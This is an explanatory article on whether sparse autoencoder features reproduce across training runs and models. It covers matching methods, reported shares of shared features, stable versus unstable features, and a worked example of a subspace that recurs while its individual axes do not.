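Features have no fixed order, so feature 3450 in one run is unrelated to feature 3450 in the next. Researchers therefore match features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They either take each feature's closest counterpart in the other dictionary or use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one to maximize total similarity. A cosine of 0.7 usually counts as a match. Chance can't explain a match that close, because in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions typically has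 a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

A match is good evidence that the feature isn't an accident of one random initialization. It doesn't rule out a quirk of the corpus, because both runs use the same text. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". A dictionary for a second model, trained on the same corpus, the Pile, had a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the first. This feature is reproducible because the Pile contains many scientific papers.

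The runs also need to start from different weights. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of one design, the archetypal SAE, to starting the dictionaries from the same point.

### How many features return

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of the features met this standard. After they trained seven more dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

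In a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared between runs. On Pythia-160M, the shared portion fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per token, and rose with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a dictionary of only 15 features five times, and 93% matched on average.

Features that reappeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some that didn't reappear also had good ones. One was labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and scored 0.87 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 to it and a label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

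### How close a match has to be

Two features with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so they can still differ greatly. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect in models that process images. Li removed a feature from one layer, separately removed the matching feature found in another training run, and compared the changes in the model's output. The match passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

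The same comparison at the edited layer has a simple formula:

$$\text{error}=1+r^2-2rc\rho .$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations across the data, and $r$ is the strength of the match's activations relative to the original's. If the activations are identical, $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1, so a direction cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. To pass in this case, $c$ has to be at least 0.875.

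Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed the test on the model's output, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when the second dictionary had a frozen random decoder. Li paired every sampled feature with another feature, however poor the match, so these percentages include features with no real counterpart.

Comparing directions alone can also mislead about names. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction without ever being active together, and can always be active together even if their directions are perpendicular. For example, one feature might contribute a direction only in French text, and its match might contribute the same direction only in German text. A name describes the text that activates a feature, so anyone reusing a name from one dictionary in another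 should compare activations as well.

### Which features return

With only two runs, a feature either returns or it doesn't. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, so that they could estimate a probability for each feature:

$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

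This is the share of the other 95 dictionaries in which some decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_j^{(k)}$ is close enough to the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but this rule is easier to satisfy because it ignores the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. The shares depend on the design of the dictionary:

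| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |

The most stable design is also the worst at reconstruction. In the main TopK setting, longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

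Stable features carry most of the useful signal. The researchers removed random groups of stable or unstable features, then measured how well the dictionary reconstructed the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted text from the reconstructions. Unstable features are active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. Removing stable features still did far more damage, even though the unstable groups had more activations in total.

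The labels of stable and unstable features also differ. Among features with reasonably good labels, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar constructions. In a test of 100 labels, GPT-5 identified the feature's group from the label alone 88% of the time. The two groups of labelled features were not matched for frequency, so some of the difference may come from the unstable features being rarer.

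When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, some features again had high label scores, but retraining showed that few were stable. This is surprising if those features mostly respond to single tokens, as features did in the random Pythia models, because the tokens are the same in every run. Perhaps each run covers a different selection of tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 of them and each dictionary has only 16,384 features.

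### A plane that returns and axes that don't

Even if individual features are unstable across training runs, together they may represent the same information. Suppose a model represents wind direction as a point on a circle, with east at (1, 0) and north at (0, 1). One run learns four features that point north, east, south and west. Another learns north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. For a wind at (0.6, 0.8), the first dictionary adds 0.6 of east to 0.8 of north. The second adds 0.99 of north-east to 0.14 of north-west to get the same point.

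Both dictionaries reconstruct every wind exactly. If all directions are equally common, both also have the same average sparsity penalty, so their loss is equal and the one training finds depends on the random start. If most winds are due north, east, south or west, the first has the lower average penalty, because it represents each of those winds with one feature at an activation of 1, while the second needs two features with activations totaling 1.41.

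Reading the top examples would produce a clear name in either run, such as "north wind" or "north-east wind". Each name may fit its feature well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has a separate component for north winds. Only the plane appears in both runs, so the name that carries over is "wind direction", which describes the four features together. The second dictionary has no north feature, although it contains the same information.

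In this example, the closest directions from the two runs are 45 degrees apart. Their cosine is 0.71, so they would barely count as matches. With more dimensions, the closest directions can be further apart. In four dimensions, every axis in one set can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every axis in another, so none match even though both sets span the same space.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of them in a single plane. The features for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The plane was much more reproducible than expected by chance.

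The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features in other runs almost as well as their own. But by the researchers' measure, the unstable features fill about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. Any 500 dimensions would contain about 65% of a random direction's squared length, so a lot of overlap is inevitable. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable features from their directions in one run. It did nearly as well on other runs, with an F1 score of up to about 0.73, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2.

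Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises from an arbitrary choice of axes. Some could be unstable because there are more rare word fragments than features to cover them. With a dictionary four times the size, the unstable share did fall from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, but it rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

Pooling several runs can help. The researchers collected features from many dictionaries, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, and its average label score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary one.

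### Good scores without the same features

A dictionary can do well on the usual tests long before its features settle, as Ghosh and colleagues found in their comparisons with 500-million-token references. For one ReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the average label score was 0.70 after 5 million tokens and 0.71 after 500 million. Reconstruction was also close to the reference early on. The features took much longer to match:

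| Training tokens | ReLU, same counterpart | ReLU, strict match | BatchTopK, same counterpart | BatchTopK, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

"Same counterpart" means that matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same feature in the reference. A strict match also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7. The looser measure is weak evidence that paired features have similar labels. In one pair with a moderate cosine, the label described medical topics in the small run and mathematical expressions and code in the reference.

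The runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely among thousands of features if the starting weights were different. A shared start would make matches more likely, so the figures for independent runs could be lower. The reported figures also shouldn't be compared with 100%, since even two full runs would probably disagree on many features.

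Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that a dictionary with suitable sparsity should learn the most common features first and keep them as it grows. In dictionaries of 4,096 features for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different text collections shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA. As the theory predicts, common features were more likely to reappear. But these models produce one vector for a whole text, and the matching rule again compared only decoder directions, so the results may not carry over to features active on single tokens.

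### Matches between two separately trained models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random initialization, then trained a dictionary for each model, using different tokens for each. Directions in separately trained models aren't comparable, so they matched features by the correlation between their activations on about 41 million tokens.

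The correlation between each feature and its closest match was 0.85 for base64, 0.91 for Arabic, and 0.92 for both Hebrew and DNA. These matches make it unlikely that the features were accidents of training, whether of the dictionary or of the language model. But the researchers had hand-picked these four features, and the median correlation across the whole dictionary was lower, at 0.72. The median for neurons was 0.46, though this comparison favors features, because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

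Both models were trained on the Pile, so even a correlation of 0.92 could reflect a pattern in that corpus, as with the PLOS ONE feature. The base64 feature has some other support, because Anthropic had earlier found a base64 neuron in models with a different architecture and somewhat different training data.
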